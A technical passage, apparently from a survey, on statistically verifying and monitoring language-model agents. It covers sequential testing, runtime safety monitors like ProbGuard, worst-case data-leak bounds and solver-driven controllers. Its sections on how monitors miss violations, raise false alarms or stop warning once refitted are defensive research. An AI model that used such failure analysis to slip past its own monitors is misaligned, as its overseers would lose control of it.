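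Wang's model suits agents that can do lasting damage, such as deleting the only copy of a file. With p = 0.60 and π = 0.05, a single stage succeeds with probability 0.60/0.65, or 92%, but ten stages all succeed with probability 45%. The chance that a call changes nothing does not affect this result, so allowing more retries can't improve it. Halving π to 0.025 raises the probability of success to 66%. The average number of calls is (1 − 0.45)/0.05, or 11, when π = 0.05, compared with 10/0.60, or about 17, without any risk of ruin. The average is lower with the risk of ruin only because more than half of the runs end early in failure.

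If the stages differ, the probability of success is the product of p/(p + π) over all stages. Wang also proves an upper bound that does not require identical calls. If every way to the goal includes at least m risky actions, and each ruins the task with probability at least π given that nothing has gone wrong before, then no strategy can succeed with probability above (1 − π)^m. For 20 such actions with a risk of 2% each, the bound is 67%. The paper is purely theoretical. To estimate p and π, a team would need to label each call as having made progress, changed nothing or ruined the task, and Wang points out that an outside observer may not be able to tell which happened.

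Zhao and colleagues extend the earlier formula for an attempt with t reviews to a task of n steps. Let s be the probability that an attempt ends in an accepted result, whether right or wrong. The share of accepted results that are wrong is q = ε · p_a^t / s, and the average cost of the whole task is n(1 + tc)/s, where c is the cost of a review in model calls. For a task of 16 steps with the coding agent's error rates and c = 1, this gives:

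| Reviews per attempt | task contains an error | average cost in model calls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 49 |
| 2 | 35% | 104 |
| 3 | 14% | 188 |

Further reviews help only if the reviewer is more likely to approve a right result than a wrong one. The table also assumes that errors in different reviews are independent. The team can avoid this assumption by measuring how often a complete attempt, including all its reviews, ends with a right result accepted and how often it ends with a wrong one accepted. The formulas for q and the cost then require only that the attempts be independent of each other.

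The formula for checkpoints applies when the agent checks its work after every k steps and repeats those k steps if it finds an error. More frequent checks add to the total number of calls but reduce the work repeated after an error. Zhao and colleagues tested the formula with GPT-6 Astra on the 16-step arithmetic chains described earlier. When each check is counted as one model call, the formula predicts that the total is lowest at k = 4, with 24.4 calls, and the measured total was 24.2. When they counted each check as 4 or 16 calls, the best choices were 8 and 16 steps, again as predicted. However, the check was a program that recognised every error, and few coding or customer-service tasks allow such a check.

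They also prove a version of this result without assuming independence. If the chance of an error in the next step stays between two limits after any history, the average number of calls lies between the values that the formula gives for those limits. For example, with error rates between 3% and 8% and a one-call check after every four steps, the 16 steps take between 22.6 and 27.9 calls on average, even if errors make further errors more likely.

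## Statistical model checking by simulation

The formulas for language-model loops all assume some kind of independence between calls or attempts. A team that doubts this assumption can run the whole agent many times and count how often a property holds. Statistical model checking turns these counts into an estimate or a decision with a stated error and confidence. The runs can come from a fitted model or from the agent itself, and these two uses are easy to confuse.

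### Simulated runs and real runs

A program simulates the coding model by drawing a random outcome for each attempt from the table of probabilities. A million runs on the fast route would put the share of wrong patches at 7.36%, give or take 0.05 percentage points. This margin covers only the sampling error around the model's answer, which a solver can compute exactly. Any error in the model also affects the simulation, including the uncertainty in the measured probabilities, which means the share could be anywhere from 2.5% to 16.3%. The 90,000 trials behind *The 4/δ Bound* were simulations of this kind.

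Statistical model checking on the real agent requires independent runs, tasks drawn from the intended distribution, and a property that someone can check for every run. It does not require defined states or a Markov assumption, because it uses only whether each run satisfies the property.

Runs are not independent if the agent keeps notes from one to the next, or if several runs edit the same repository. Running them in parallel can also bias the result. D'Argenio, Legay and colleagues (2014) point out in *Smart Sampling for Lightweight Verification of Markov Decision Processes* that runs with different outcomes usually take different amounts of time. If a team starts 1,000 runs and analyses the first 738 to finish, its sample contains too many quick runs. For the coding agent, these would mostly be runs that submitted a patch on the first attempt.

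The tasks should be a random sample of those the agent will face, ideally with a new task for each run, because repeated runs on the same few tasks support a claim only about those tasks.

Hidden tests can check whether a patch is correct. If another language model judges the patches instead, its mistakes affect the result. In *AgentAssay*, Bhardwaj (2026) treats the agent and such a judge as a single random process. If the judge overlooks a fifth of the wrong patches, the measured share of wrong patches falls from 7.4% to 5.9%, and more runs only narrow the interval around 5.9%.

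### Fixing the number of runs in advance

Let p be the true probability of the property and p̂ the share of n independent runs in which it holds. The Okamoto bound, a special case of Hoeffding's inequality, limits the chance of a large error:

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 · e^(−2nε²)

To keep this chance at or below δ, the team needs

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

With 95% confidence, this gives 738 runs for an error of 0.05 and 18,445 for an error of 0.01, however many states the agent has. Bhardwaj puts the cost of a complex run with a leading model at $5 to $15, so 738 runs would cost roughly $3,700 to $11,100.

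The bound is safe but requires more runs than necessary. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) recommends the exact Clopper-Pearson interval instead, which needs at most 9,701 runs for an error of 0.01 and about 400 for 0.05. The worst case occurs when the property holds in half of the runs, so a team that knows its failures are rarer can use fewer runs.

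The team can first use a pilot to bound the probability of a wrong patch, then estimate it with new runs, as long as the two stages share the permitted 5% chance of error. Suppose a pilot of 500 runs contains 37 wrong patches. The 99% confidence interval for the probability then has an upper limit of about 11%. The pilot uses 1% of the permitted 5%, so the second stage needs 96% confidence. Estimating the probability to within 0.01 at that level takes about 4,200 new runs, because the worst case is now a probability of 11% instead of 50%.

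Common advice for testing agents involves far fewer runs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests 10 to 50 per task, with a passing mark of 80% for a task that should succeed 90% of the time and 100% for a safety-critical task. With ten runs, an agent whose true success rate is only 70% has a 38% chance of reaching the 80% mark. An agent that fails in 5% of runs has a 60% chance of passing a ten-run safety test and an 8% chance of passing a 50-run test.

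The choice of interval also matters when a result is close to the required rate. AgentAssay returns pass, fail or inconclusive, depending on whether a 95% interval lies above, below or across the required rate. With 180 successes in 200 runs and a required rate of 85%, its default Wilson interval starts just above 85%, so the agent passes. The exact interval starts just below 85%, so the verdict would be inconclusive. This is safer because the Wilson interval reaches its stated confidence only on average.

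### Wald's sequential test

Often the team only wants to know whether the share of wrong patches is below 10%. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test can usually settle this with fewer runs than an estimate needs. No test can reliably tell 9.99% from 10.01%, so the team first chooses an indifference region, such as 8% to 12%, in which it accepts either answer. The test then compares how well the two ends of this region explain the data. After n runs with k wrong patches, the ratio is

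(0.08/0.12)^k · (0.92/0.88)^(n−k)

Let α be the permitted chance of answering "below 10%" when the share is 12% or more, and β the permitted chance of answering "not below 10%" when it is 8% or less. With both at 5%, the test works as follows:

1. Start with a ratio of 1.
2. After a run with a wrong patch, multiply the ratio by 0.667. After any other run, multiply it by 1.045.
3. If the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α = 19, stop and answer "below 10%". If it falls to β/(1 − α) = 1/19, stop and answer "not below 10%". Otherwise, run the agent again.

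These limits are slightly approximate and guarantee error rates of at most 1/19, or 5.3%. If no run ends with a wrong patch, the test stops after 67 runs, and each wrong patch adds about ten more. The average length depends on the true share:

| True share of wrong patches | average number of runs | answer "below 10%" |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 84 | almost always |
| 7.4% | 250 | 99% |
| 10% | 500 | about half the time |
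| 12% | 300 | 5% |
| 20% | 70 | almost never |

A test with a fixed sample size and the same error rates needs about 600 runs. Wald's test therefore saves the most runs when the agent is clearly good or clearly bad. However, an individual test can take much longer than average. If the budget runs out before the test reaches a decision, the result is "undecided", even if the ratio is close to one of the limits.

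Bhardwaj applied the test to simple agents for shopping, customer support and coding, and compared it with a fixed sample of 100 runs. The test stopped after 22 runs every time, because every agent passed every run and the stopping point then depends only on the test's settings. No pass rate fell, so the experiment could not show whether the test detects a fall.

Some of the paper's other estimates are too optimistic. For a required pass rate of 90%, a ten-point drop to detect, α = 0.05 and β = 0.10, Bhardwaj gives average test lengths of 52 runs for a good agent and 34 for one that has got worse, but the paper's own formulas give about 54 for both.

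AgentAssay also offers a "warm start", which includes results from an earlier version of the agent in the ratio. With this example's settings, 20 successful runs of the old version are enough to push the ratio past the limit for a pass before the new version has run. A test meant to detect a change between versions should start with the ratio at 1.

### Stopping when the result looks good

The thresholds in Wald's test account for stopping based on the results so far, but ordinary confidence intervals do not. Suppose the true share of wrong patches is exactly 10%, and the team wants to claim that it is lower. If the team computes one 95% interval after a fixed number of runs, the upper limit falls below 10% with probability at most 2.5%. If it instead computes the interval after every run and stops as soon as the upper limit is below 10%, it makes the false claim within the first 100 runs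 with probability 6.0%. With no cap on the number of runs, it eventually makes the false claim with probability 1.

Stopping once the interval is narrow has a similar problem, because the interval tends to be narrower when the estimate is too low. The textbook interval for a share is p̂ ± 1.96 · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n). If the first 20 runs contain no wrong patch, this is 0 ± 0, so the team stops and reports a share of 0%. For an agent with a true share of 7.4%, this happens 22% of the time.

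Budde and colleagues tested a rule of this kind, named after Chow and Robbins, on 44 benchmarks for expected costs. Its intervals should have contained the true value 95% of the time, but on one benchmark they did so only 72% of the time. Of the ten tools they surveyed that could estimate a probability to a chosen precision, only two used a sound method by default, and PRISM 4.8.1 was not one of them. Their own tool, MODES, now calculates the number of runs in advance from the exact interval.

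Confidence sequences, which Kueffner and colleagues recommend for estimated transition probabilities, avoid both errors. Hsu and Shekhar (2026) construct them in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* for a model that answers benchmark questions one at a time. The method is based on betting. If the true share is 12%, the ratio in Wald's test behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game, since 0.12 × 0.667 + 0.88 × 1.045 = 1. A gambler who starts a fair game with 1 unit and cannot go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 units. Whenever the ratio reaches 20, the team can therefore reject a share of 12% or more with 95% confidence. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) describes this as Wald's test without its lower limit. To build a confidence sequence, the team runs a similar game for every possible share and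 keeps the shares for which the gambler has not yet reached 20 units.

Their method can also choose the next question based on earlier answers, which should narrow the interval faster. But in their experiments, choosing questions at random was sometimes better.

*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) argues that a Bayesian evaluation can stop once its estimate is precise enough, because the posterior depends only on the prior and the data. The posterior does have this property, but the property doesn't limit how often the team makes a false claim at a given true share. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, reports that Bayes factors, the Bayesian counterpart of Wald's ratio, are unaffected by the stopping rule only under specific conditions on the prior and the hypotheses.

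### Average costs and expensive runs

An average quantity, such as the number of model calls per run, is harder to estimate than a probability because a few rare runs can dominate it. Suppose one run in 1,000 gets stuck and makes 1,000 model calls, while every other run makes one. The true average is about 2, but a sample of 500 runs has a 61% chance of containing no stuck runs, which gives an estimate of exactly 1. In a similar example, Budde and colleagues found that the usual 95% confidence interval contained the true average only 39% of the time.

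Without a known limit on calls per run, no statistical method can rule out rare runs that make enough calls to change the average substantially. The scaffold can enforce such a limit. If no run can make more than ten calls, 738 runs are enough to estimate the average to within half a call with 95% confidence.

*Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) uses the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality to bound the whole distribution of costs. With n runs and confidence 1 − δ, the true share of runs that cost at most x is within √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of the observed share for every x. This margin is 0.05 for 738 runs and 95% confidence. The true 90th percentile of cost therefore lies between the 85th and 95th percentiles of the recorded costs, even if the scaffold sets no cost limit. The same runs bound the other percentiles without splitting the permitted error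 δ among them, but they give no upper bound for percentiles above the 95th.

### Open choices and policy sampling

A simulator has to resolve every open choice to produce a run. Many tools do this by picking an action at random, which doesn't give the worst case. For the coding agent, random choice gives 4.9% wrong patches, while the maximum is 7.4%. D'Argenio and colleagues use the example of a computer virus spreading through a network. If the virus can choose its next target, a model with fixed infection probabilities can badly underestimate the danger to a particular machine.

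When the team runs the real agent, the language model makes choices at its usual rates, so the team does not have to specify them. The team still has to specify how the customer behaves, and random test messages do not show what a cheating customer could achieve.

Policy sampling looks for bad policies by trying many at random. D'Argenio and colleagues give each policy a number. At every step, the simulator hashes this number together with the history of the run and uses the result to pick the action. A policy therefore always picks the same action after the same history, and the simulator never has to store the policy as a table. The simulator runs each policy many times and reports the highest failure rate.

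Choosing the highest of many estimates favours policies that were merely unlucky, so each estimate needs a stricter confidence level. For 1,000 policies and an error of 0.05, the Okamoto bound rises from 738 to 2,120 runs per policy, or 2.1 million in total. "Smart sampling" needs fewer runs. It uses a small share of them for a first comparison, then drops the less promising policies and gives their runs to the rest. If a single estimate takes 738 runs, this reduces the number of runs by a factor of more than 64, according to D'Argenio and colleagues' formula.

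The method works well if bad policies are common. Twenty random picks from the coding agent's eight fixed policies have a 93% chance of including the worst one. But suppose an agent with four tools causes damage only if it picks one particular tool at each of ten steps. Only one policy in about a million does this, so 1,000 random picks have a 0.1% chance of including it. *Scalable Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2013), which introduced the method, states that the method samples from only a subset of all policies.

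As Meggendorfer and colleagues note, policy sampling gives only one-sided bounds. If a sampled policy fails in 20% of runs, this shows that the maximum failure probability over all policies is at least about 20%. If all the sampled policies are safe, the maximum could still be anything, so the method can refute a safety claim but can't establish one.

### Properties without a time limit

The simulator needs a stopping rule to decide whether a run ever reaches a forbidden state. This is simple for the coding agent, which stops after three attempts, but the server agent from the earlier example ends its run with probability only 0.001 per check. If the team cuts every run off after 1,000 checks, 38% have ended with a correct alarm and 37% are still undecided. The true share of runs that end with a correct alarm could then be anywhere from 38% to 75%, apart from sampling error. After 5,000 checks,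 the range narrows to 59.6% to 60.3%, around the correct 60%. Counting undecided runs as "no" would make the estimate too low, which is dangerous if the property is a failure.

In a fitted model, a simulation run can stop once it enters a dead end, a group of states that has no exit and contains no target. Recognising a dead end from samples requires knowing a minimum for the transition probabilities, recording the visited states and allotting part of the permitted error to this step. Budde and colleagues instead assume that every dead end is a single state, which is true of most published models.

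For expected costs, they prove that a safe cut-off always exists in a finite chain, but theirs is far too large to use. For a chain with five states, a minimum transition probability of 0.05 and a cost of at most 1 per state, the cut-off is more than 500 million steps. As with interval models, limiting the number of calls is simpler.

### Rare failures

To show that a failure occurs in fewer than one run in a million, a team would need over three million runs without a failure. Importance sampling simulates a changed model in which the failure is common, and weights each failing run by its probability in the original model divided by its probability in the changed one. Splitting divides the path to the failure into stages and starts many new runs from states that have reached the next stage. If one run in 100 completes each of three stages, a few thousand partial runs can estimate a probability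 of one in a million. Importance sampling needs known transition probabilities, so it suits fitted models better than real agents. Splitting only needs a way to save and restore the agent's state. The intervals above don't automatically apply to either method, and Budde and colleagues leave this problem for later work because the weighted results may have no upper limit.

### MultiVeStA and a simulation with a language-model agent

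MultiVeStA is a statistical model checker that can control almost any existing simulator. According to *Statistical Model Checking of the Island Model* (Blando, Fagiolo and colleagues, 2026), it requires only independent runs, and it adds batches of them until the confidence interval is narrow enough. Budde and colleagues identify this stopping rule as the Chow-Robbins rule and list it as unsound.

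*Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues, July 2026) applies MultiVeStA to a simulation that contains a language-model agent. The simulation is based on Schelling's model of segregation, in which simulated people of two groups live on a grid and move if too few of their neighbours belong to their own group. In the new version, one of the simulated people asks a language model to classify the neighbours. Each neighbour is described by the sentence "Sky is beautiful" or "Fire is beautiful", and the language model calls one tool to count it as similar or another to count it as different.

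They first tested four sizes of the open-weight model Qwen3.5. The two smallest sometimes chose the wrong tool or got stuck, while the models with 4 and 9 billion parameters passed every check. For the full comparison, they estimated the share of satisfied people at each of 60 steps, with 95% intervals at most ten percentage points wide. Both versions of the simulation needed 20 runs. The original took about 2 seconds, and the version with the language model took 8,917 seconds, or about 7.3 seconds per model call. Statistical tests showed no difference between the two simulations at any step.

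Blando and colleagues conclude that the language model does not change the dynamics. However, only one of the roughly 320 people on the grid has a language model, so even if that person always made the wrong decision, the share would directly change by only about 0.3 percentage points. The temperature was also zero and there were only two possible descriptions, so the language model's output could vary little. The study shows that the tool can control such a simulation, but not how 320 language-model agents would behave.

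At this speed, the 738 runs that the Okamoto bound requires for an error of 0.05 would take almost four days, and the 18,445 runs for an error of 0.01 would take 95 days.

### When simulation beats solving

Simulation has no advantage over an exact solution for a fitted model with a few dozen states, but it becomes useful when the model is too large to build. Budde and colleagues (2025) analysed a chain with 17 billion states, in which a collector draws random coupons until the set is complete. From 100 simulated runs, they found that the number of draws within which 30% of runs finish is between 9 and 11. Three parallel coding agents with 7 billion joint states would be no harder to simulate if a policy determines all their choices.

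Bhardwaj rejects model checkers such as PRISM for agents because natural language makes the number of states practically infinite. A state abstraction removes this obstacle but adds assumptions that may be wrong. If the team only wants the current agent's overall failure rate, running the agent directly is better, because a fitted chain needs just as many runs. A fitted model is worth the extra assumptions for questions that the runs don't answer directly, such as which order of routes is best.

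## Warnings and decisions during a run

A team can also use a fitted model during a run to estimate how likely the run is to end well from its current state. Value iteration has already computed this probability for every state, so the team only has to save the results. For a coding agent that always takes the fast route, the chance of ending with a correct patch is 88.4% with three attempts left, 81.0% with two and 60.0% with one.

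After every step, a monitor maps the agent's situation to a state, looks up the probability and compares it with a threshold. If the scaffold calls a person whenever the chance of a correct patch is below 70%, it does so after two rejections. The chance of a wrong patch would be a poor trigger, because it falls with every rejection as fewer attempts remain.

The team can compute this rule's effect in advance by treating the state with one attempt left as a final state. Under the rule, a person takes over 12.3% of runs. Wrong patches fall from 7.4% to 6.8% of runs, and correct patches fall from 88.4% to 81.0%. The agent would have fixed 60% of the handed-over bugs by itself.

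### ProbGuard's monitor

ProbGuard applies this method to the chains that Wang and colleagues learned from 30 traces per task. One of their safety rules is that a household agent must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Each state records whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether the time limit has passed. A state is unsafe if the stove is on, the agent is out of the kitchen, and the limit has passed. For each state, PRISM computes `P=? [ G !"unsafe" ]`, the probability that a run from that state never enters an unsafe state (G means "always").

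Computing this probability took 430 milliseconds per decision, so ProbGuard computes the results in advance and stores them in a table. With the table, the monitor adds less than 50 milliseconds per decision for models with up to 32 states.

If the probability of staying safe is below the threshold, the scaffold can stop the agent, ask a person or add a warning to the prompt. ProbGuard's warning includes the safety rule, the current state, and the risky transition and its probability. In the paper's example, the agent plans to leave the kitchen with the stove on. Its probability of staying safe is 0.86, below the threshold of 0.9, so it receives a warning. The language model still picks the next action, and the warning may not change it.

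Some rules contain a deadline. For example, a car must start moving within ten seconds once the light is green and the road is clear. ProbGuard handles such rules by adding a countdown to the state. The countdown starts at 100 control cycles, ends when the car moves, and leads to a violation state if it runs out. A software team could use the same construction for a rule that the agent must run the tests within three steps of an edit.

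### Household tasks

Wang and colleagues tested the monitor on SafeAgentBench, a benchmark of simulated household tasks, with GPT-4o mini as the agent's language model. The last column below is the ratio of the two before it:

| Response | unsafe runs | completed tasks | completed tasks per unsafe run |
|---|---|---|---|
| no monitor | 40.63% | 59.38% | 1.5 |
| stop below 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% | 1.7 |
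| stop below 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% | 1.9 |
| stop below 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% | 3.9 |
| stop below 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% | 4.0 |
| warn below 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% | 3.4 |

Without a monitor, the two rates add up to 100%, so apparently every run either completed its task or became unsafe. Stopping at 0.9 prevented 94% of the unsafe runs but also lost 82% of the completed tasks. Stopping runs at random would lower both rates by the same proportion, so the learned chain is better than chance, but it still can't distinguish dangerous runs from harmless ones very well.

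Raising the threshold for stopping from 0.7 to 0.9 halves both rates, so the ratio barely changes. If a team considers an unsafe run more than four times as bad as a completed task is good, not using this agent is better than using any of these settings. If an unsafe run is only twice as bad, warning the agent is the best option in the table. Warnings also beat stopping at 0.5 on both measures, although the experiment tested them at only one threshold and with a small model from 2024.

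The paper also compares ProbGuard with AgentSpec, an earlier monitor with handwritten rules. ProbGuard used 12% fewer tokens, but the comparison does not show which monitor prevented more unsafe runs.

### Driving and false alarms

Apollo, the self-driving system in the driving tests, combines neural networks with handwritten control logic instead of using a language model. In seven scenarios that ended in a collision or a traffic violation, ProbGuard always gave a warning beforehand. Wang and colleagues also ran it on safe traces from six scenarios to count false alarms:

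| Threshold | false alarms on safe traces | shortest warning | median warning | longest warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0% | 0.01 s | 6.22 s | 15.84 s |
| 0.5 | 75% | 0.01 s | 9.33 s | 23.02 s |
| 0.7 | 100% | 0.77 s | 15.84 s | 38.66 s |

The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, comes from the threshold at which the monitor flagged every safe trace. A monitor that always gives a warning would also detect every violation, so the perfect detection rate at that threshold is little evidence that the monitor can distinguish unsafe traces from safe ones. At a threshold of 0.3, where there were no false alarms, three of the seven warnings came less than a second before the violation, and the monitor needs about a tenth of a second.

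The learned probabilities help explain the false alarms. In a left-turn scenario, the chain gives a slow car a 47% chance of a collision when nobody else has priority, and a 57% chance when another vehicle does. With a threshold of 0.7, both states trigger a warning. These risks are high partly because the scenarios come from a collection of traffic violations. A chain fitted to ordinary driving would probably give much lower risks, so the same thresholds would produce fewer false alarms.

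ProbGuard's warnings mostly came earlier than those of REDriver, an earlier monitor that measures how close the car's speed, distances and other signals are to a violation. But Wang and colleagues report ProbGuard's false alarms and not REDriver's. A fair comparison would set both monitors to the same false-alarm rate.

### Interventions change the fitted behaviour

A chain learned from unmonitored runs describes an agent that never receives a warning. Its probabilities are right for deciding whether a run needs help, but they don't predict what the agent does after a warning. The warning adds text to the agent's context, while the monitor keeps using probabilities measured without that text. Stopping a run doesn't cause this problem, because there are no later steps to predict.

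Refitting the chain to monitored runs can make the monitor stop giving useful warnings. Suppose 40% of the runs in which the agent leaves the kitchen with the stove on become unsafe, and a warning lowers this to 10%. The monitor warns the agent when the chance of staying safe is below 70%, so it warns here, where the chance is 60%. The team then refits the chain to logs in which the agent always received the warning. The new chain gives a 90% chance of staying safe, so the monitor stops warning and the risk returns to 40%.

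The team can avoid this by making the intervention an action in a Markov decision process, with separate counts for "continue" and "warn". The team then needs data on both actions in the same states, for example from a simulator that leaves out the warning at random. The model checker can use these counts to compute when a warning helps. Wang and colleagues collect all their traces before deployment and never update the chain during monitoring. This avoids the feedback loop, but the chain doesn't reflect later changes in the agent.

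### Bounding the risk of the run so far

*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* avoids the problem by not predicting the agent's behaviour. Its monitor intercepts each tool call and bounds the probability that the call would break a rule, given what the agent has already done. The bound holds however the uncertain facts about data and tools are correlated.

In the paper's example, an agent removes sensitive data from file A, combines the result with file B, copies it and tries to send it to another company. A classifier puts the chance of sensitive data at 90% for file A and 20% for file B. The redaction tool fails 10% of the time. Each command has a rule: a copy is sensitive if the original is, a merged file is sensitive if either part is, and a redacted file is sensitive if the original was and the tool failed. The worst case then follows in two steps:

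1. The redacted file is sensitive with probability at most 10%, the smaller of 90% and 10%. This happens if the tool fails only on files that contain sensitive data.
2. The merged file is sensitive with probability at most 10% + 20% = 30%. This happens if the two parts are never sensitive at the same time.

If the three facts were independent, the result would be 27.2%. A monitor that blocks at 30% would therefore allow the transfer under independence and block it in the worst case.

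The exact calculation needs one variable for every combination of true and false facts, or 64 for the six facts here, and the number doubles with each new fact. The monitor therefore tracks only the probabilities of single facts and of pairs. The resulting problem is a semidefinite program, which a solver can handle in polynomial time, and its result is never below the exact worst case. On two benchmarks of agents that use a terminal or other tools, this calculation took about 0.2 and 0.3 seconds per run on average.

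The monitor caught every violation on these benchmarks, and at least 98% of the runs it blocked were violations. A method that assumed independence missed between 8% and 40% of them. A "violation" here is a run whose exact worst-case risk exceeds the chosen limit, and the researchers generated the classifier probabilities at random. The experiment therefore shows that the faster calculation is close to the exact one, but it doesn't show how many real leaks the monitor would prevent.

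The bounds also become too pessimistic in long runs. If an agent merges 20 files that each have a 5% chance of containing sensitive data, the worst-case bound on the chance that the merged file contains any is 100%, but the chance is only 64% if the files are independent. The team must define in advance what each tool does to sensitive data, which is hard when an agent writes and runs its own scripts. The method also assumes that an attacker can't influence the error rates of the classifiers and tools.

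These bounds still hold when the prompt or language model changes, because they don't depend on how the agent tends to behave. But the monitor can only check a call once the agent has proposed it, whereas a chain like ProbGuard's can warn several steps earlier.

### Bellman language models

With all these monitors, the language model still chooses every move. In *Solving the Recurring Decisions of LLM Agents*, Vatsa and Eiers (2026) use a solved model to choose some of the moves. When the state determines the next message or tool call, a controller sends it. Otherwise, the language model takes the turn. They call the combination a Bellman language model, after the Bellman equations.

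The main test is the telecom part of τ²-bench, in which an agent helps simulated customers repair their phone service. The state records the kind of problem, whether it is fixed, anything that prevents a fix, and the next check to make. The actions are looking up account information, running one of 14 checks, making a repair, closing the case, and handing it to a person. The cost is the number of customer turns.

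The fault probabilities are frequencies in the training cases. For instance, the customer was abroad with roaming switched off in 750 of the 1,013 training cases about picture messages, or 74%. The number of turns each check takes comes from conversations in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved the problem. Asking about travel took 1.20 turns on average, and checking the SIM card took 2.86.

For telecom, solving the model amounts to sorting the checks. Suppose there is exactly one fault, and two neighbouring checks find it with probabilities p₁ and p₂ at costs c₁ and c₂. Making check 1 first contributes p₁c₁ + p₂(c₁ + c₂) to the expected cost, and making check 2 first contributes p₂c₂ + p₁(c₁ + c₂). Check 1 should therefore come first if

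p₁ / c₁ > p₂ / c₂

The best order runs from the highest to the lowest probability per turn, which is 0.61 for the travel question and 0.18 for the SIM card. This rule is only approximate when there are several faults at once. The controller follows the three stages of the benchmark's troubleshooting guide and sorts only within each stage.

The following results are for 114 test tasks, with Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, or Opus as the language model:

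| Agent | tasks solved | model calls per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen alone | 31 | 18.4 |
| Qwen with the solved policy in its prompt | 69 | 23.1 |
| controller without a language model | 90 | 0 |
| controller and Qwen, computed order | 102 | 4.9 |
| controller and Qwen, the guide's order | 103 | 4.0 |
| controller and Qwen, random order | 97 | 6.5 |
| Opus alone | 111 | 17.0 |
| controller and Opus | 113 | 0.61 |

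The controller helps Qwen greatly and removes most of the calls to Opus. But the computed order of checks is no better than the guide's, and a random order does nearly as well. Vatsa and Eiers conclude that the gain comes from making every relevant check and not giving up early. Without the controller, Qwen failed 83 times, and in 76 of those cases it handed the customer to a person while the solved policy still had an action to try. A carefully written script might therefore have done about as well without probabilities.

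The language model remains available for states that are new to the controller. The last 179 training conversations contained no new state, so with 95% confidence fewer than 3/179, or 1.7%, of similar conversations would contain one. In the tests, 2 of 965 conversations did. The 1.7% bound does not apply if the mix of customers changes, and real customers may vary more than simulated ones.

The optimisation itself mattered more in inventory control, where the agent decides how much stock to order. The controller, which makes no model calls there, scored 0.625 on the benchmark, compared with 0.538 for the best published method. About half of its gain over a standard ordering rule came from better estimates of demand and delivery times, and the rest came from better decisions.

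When a software test fails, the controller decides whether the failure is a real fault or a random one. Overlooking a real fault loses two hours of developer time, undoing a harmless change loses one hour, and asking a person takes 15 minutes. If b is the probability of a real fault, the expected time lost in minutes is 120b for ignoring the failure, 60(1 − b) for undoing the change and 15 for asking. The controller should therefore ignore the failure if b is below 0.125, undo the change if b is above 0.75, and ask a person in between. An error in b changes the decision only if it moves b across one of these limits.

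On validation data, the failures that the controller rated most likely to be real faults were real only 72% of the time, so undoing the change was the wrong choice. Correcting the probabilities lowered the average cost per failure from $16.18 to $14.16. A simple rule that reran each test once and then asked a person cost $13.23 per failure, which is not significantly different from $14.16.

Computed decisions helped little when the agent had to resolve issues in SymPy, a mathematics library. With the best of three solution methods, the agent succeeded in 19 of 63 runs, compared with 14 without a controller, and the difference was not significant. The state determined only 15% to 22% of the agent's turns, because most of the work was writing code. A team can estimate this share from existing logs before it builds a controller.

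### Reusable plans checked before each run

The language model can also do all its work before the run, as in Gross's method of writing network weights. In *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Arya, Mora and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes a short list of rules, and PRISM checks them on every new environment before they are used.

In their grid worlds, a state contains the agent's position, the goals it has reached and the position of a moving obstacle. The agent can choose to move in any of four directions. It moves as intended with probability 0.7 and slips to each side with probability 0.15. These probabilities are given, not estimated. The agent must reach each of three goals with probability at least 0.8, visit them in the right order and avoid the obstacle.

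A rule might allow any move that brings the agent closer to the next goal and can't slip into the obstacle's path. Because the rules refer to such features instead of fixed coordinates, the same list of rules can work on maps of different sizes. If a rule allows several moves, PRISM uses interval iteration to compute the worst case over all of them. A list passes only if the less favourable bound meets every requirement.

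Before each run, the system checks its current list on the new map. If the list fails, the system tries the others in its library, and if none passes, it asks the language model for a new one. In the paper's example, the worst-case probability of reaching the second goal before the third is 0.793 with the current list, just below the required 0.8. The language model then writes a list that achieves 0.822.

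Lists written by Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 passed on 91% of the random test maps and 89% of the maps with a regular layout, although many of the maps were larger than those the model had seen. Policies trained by reinforcement learning passed on 77% and 60%, respectively. The language model's pass rate on random maps fell to 77% when it started over after each failure instead of using feedback from PRISM.

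Checking an existing list took a median of 2.7 seconds, while writing a new one took 808 seconds. Computing the best policy for each map with PRISM took 15 to 103 times as long as checking a list. On 14-by-14 maps, writing a new list therefore saved time over PRISM after about three uses.

The method was less successful in a version of Pac-Man in which the risk of being caught could not exceed 56%. No list passed for games of 50 or 100 steps. For 50 steps, the limit was only 0.9 percentage points above the lowest possible risk.

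Arya and colleagues note that the guarantees hold only if the model of the environment is exact. If a robot's chance of slipping were estimated from measurements, a worst case of 0.822 might not leave enough margin above 0.8. Replacing the slip probabilities with intervals would be a natural extension.

### Adapting a prompt to the reader

A decision model can also describe the person who reads the agent's output. *Mind the Prompt* (Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues, 2026) presents COMPASS, a system that uses such a model to choose the level of detail, tone and format when a language model explains a plan for a team of robots and people.

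The system receives only predictions of the reader's attention and understanding, such as "low attention", so the model is a partially observable MDP. It includes the probability of every combination of true and predicted levels. These probabilities would come from a neural network's measured error rates, but the study assumes that such a network exists and sets the values from domain knowledge.

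The rewards depend on how often similar readers have accepted each option. After a acceptances and b rejections, the estimated acceptance rate is

r = (a + 1) / (a + b + 2)

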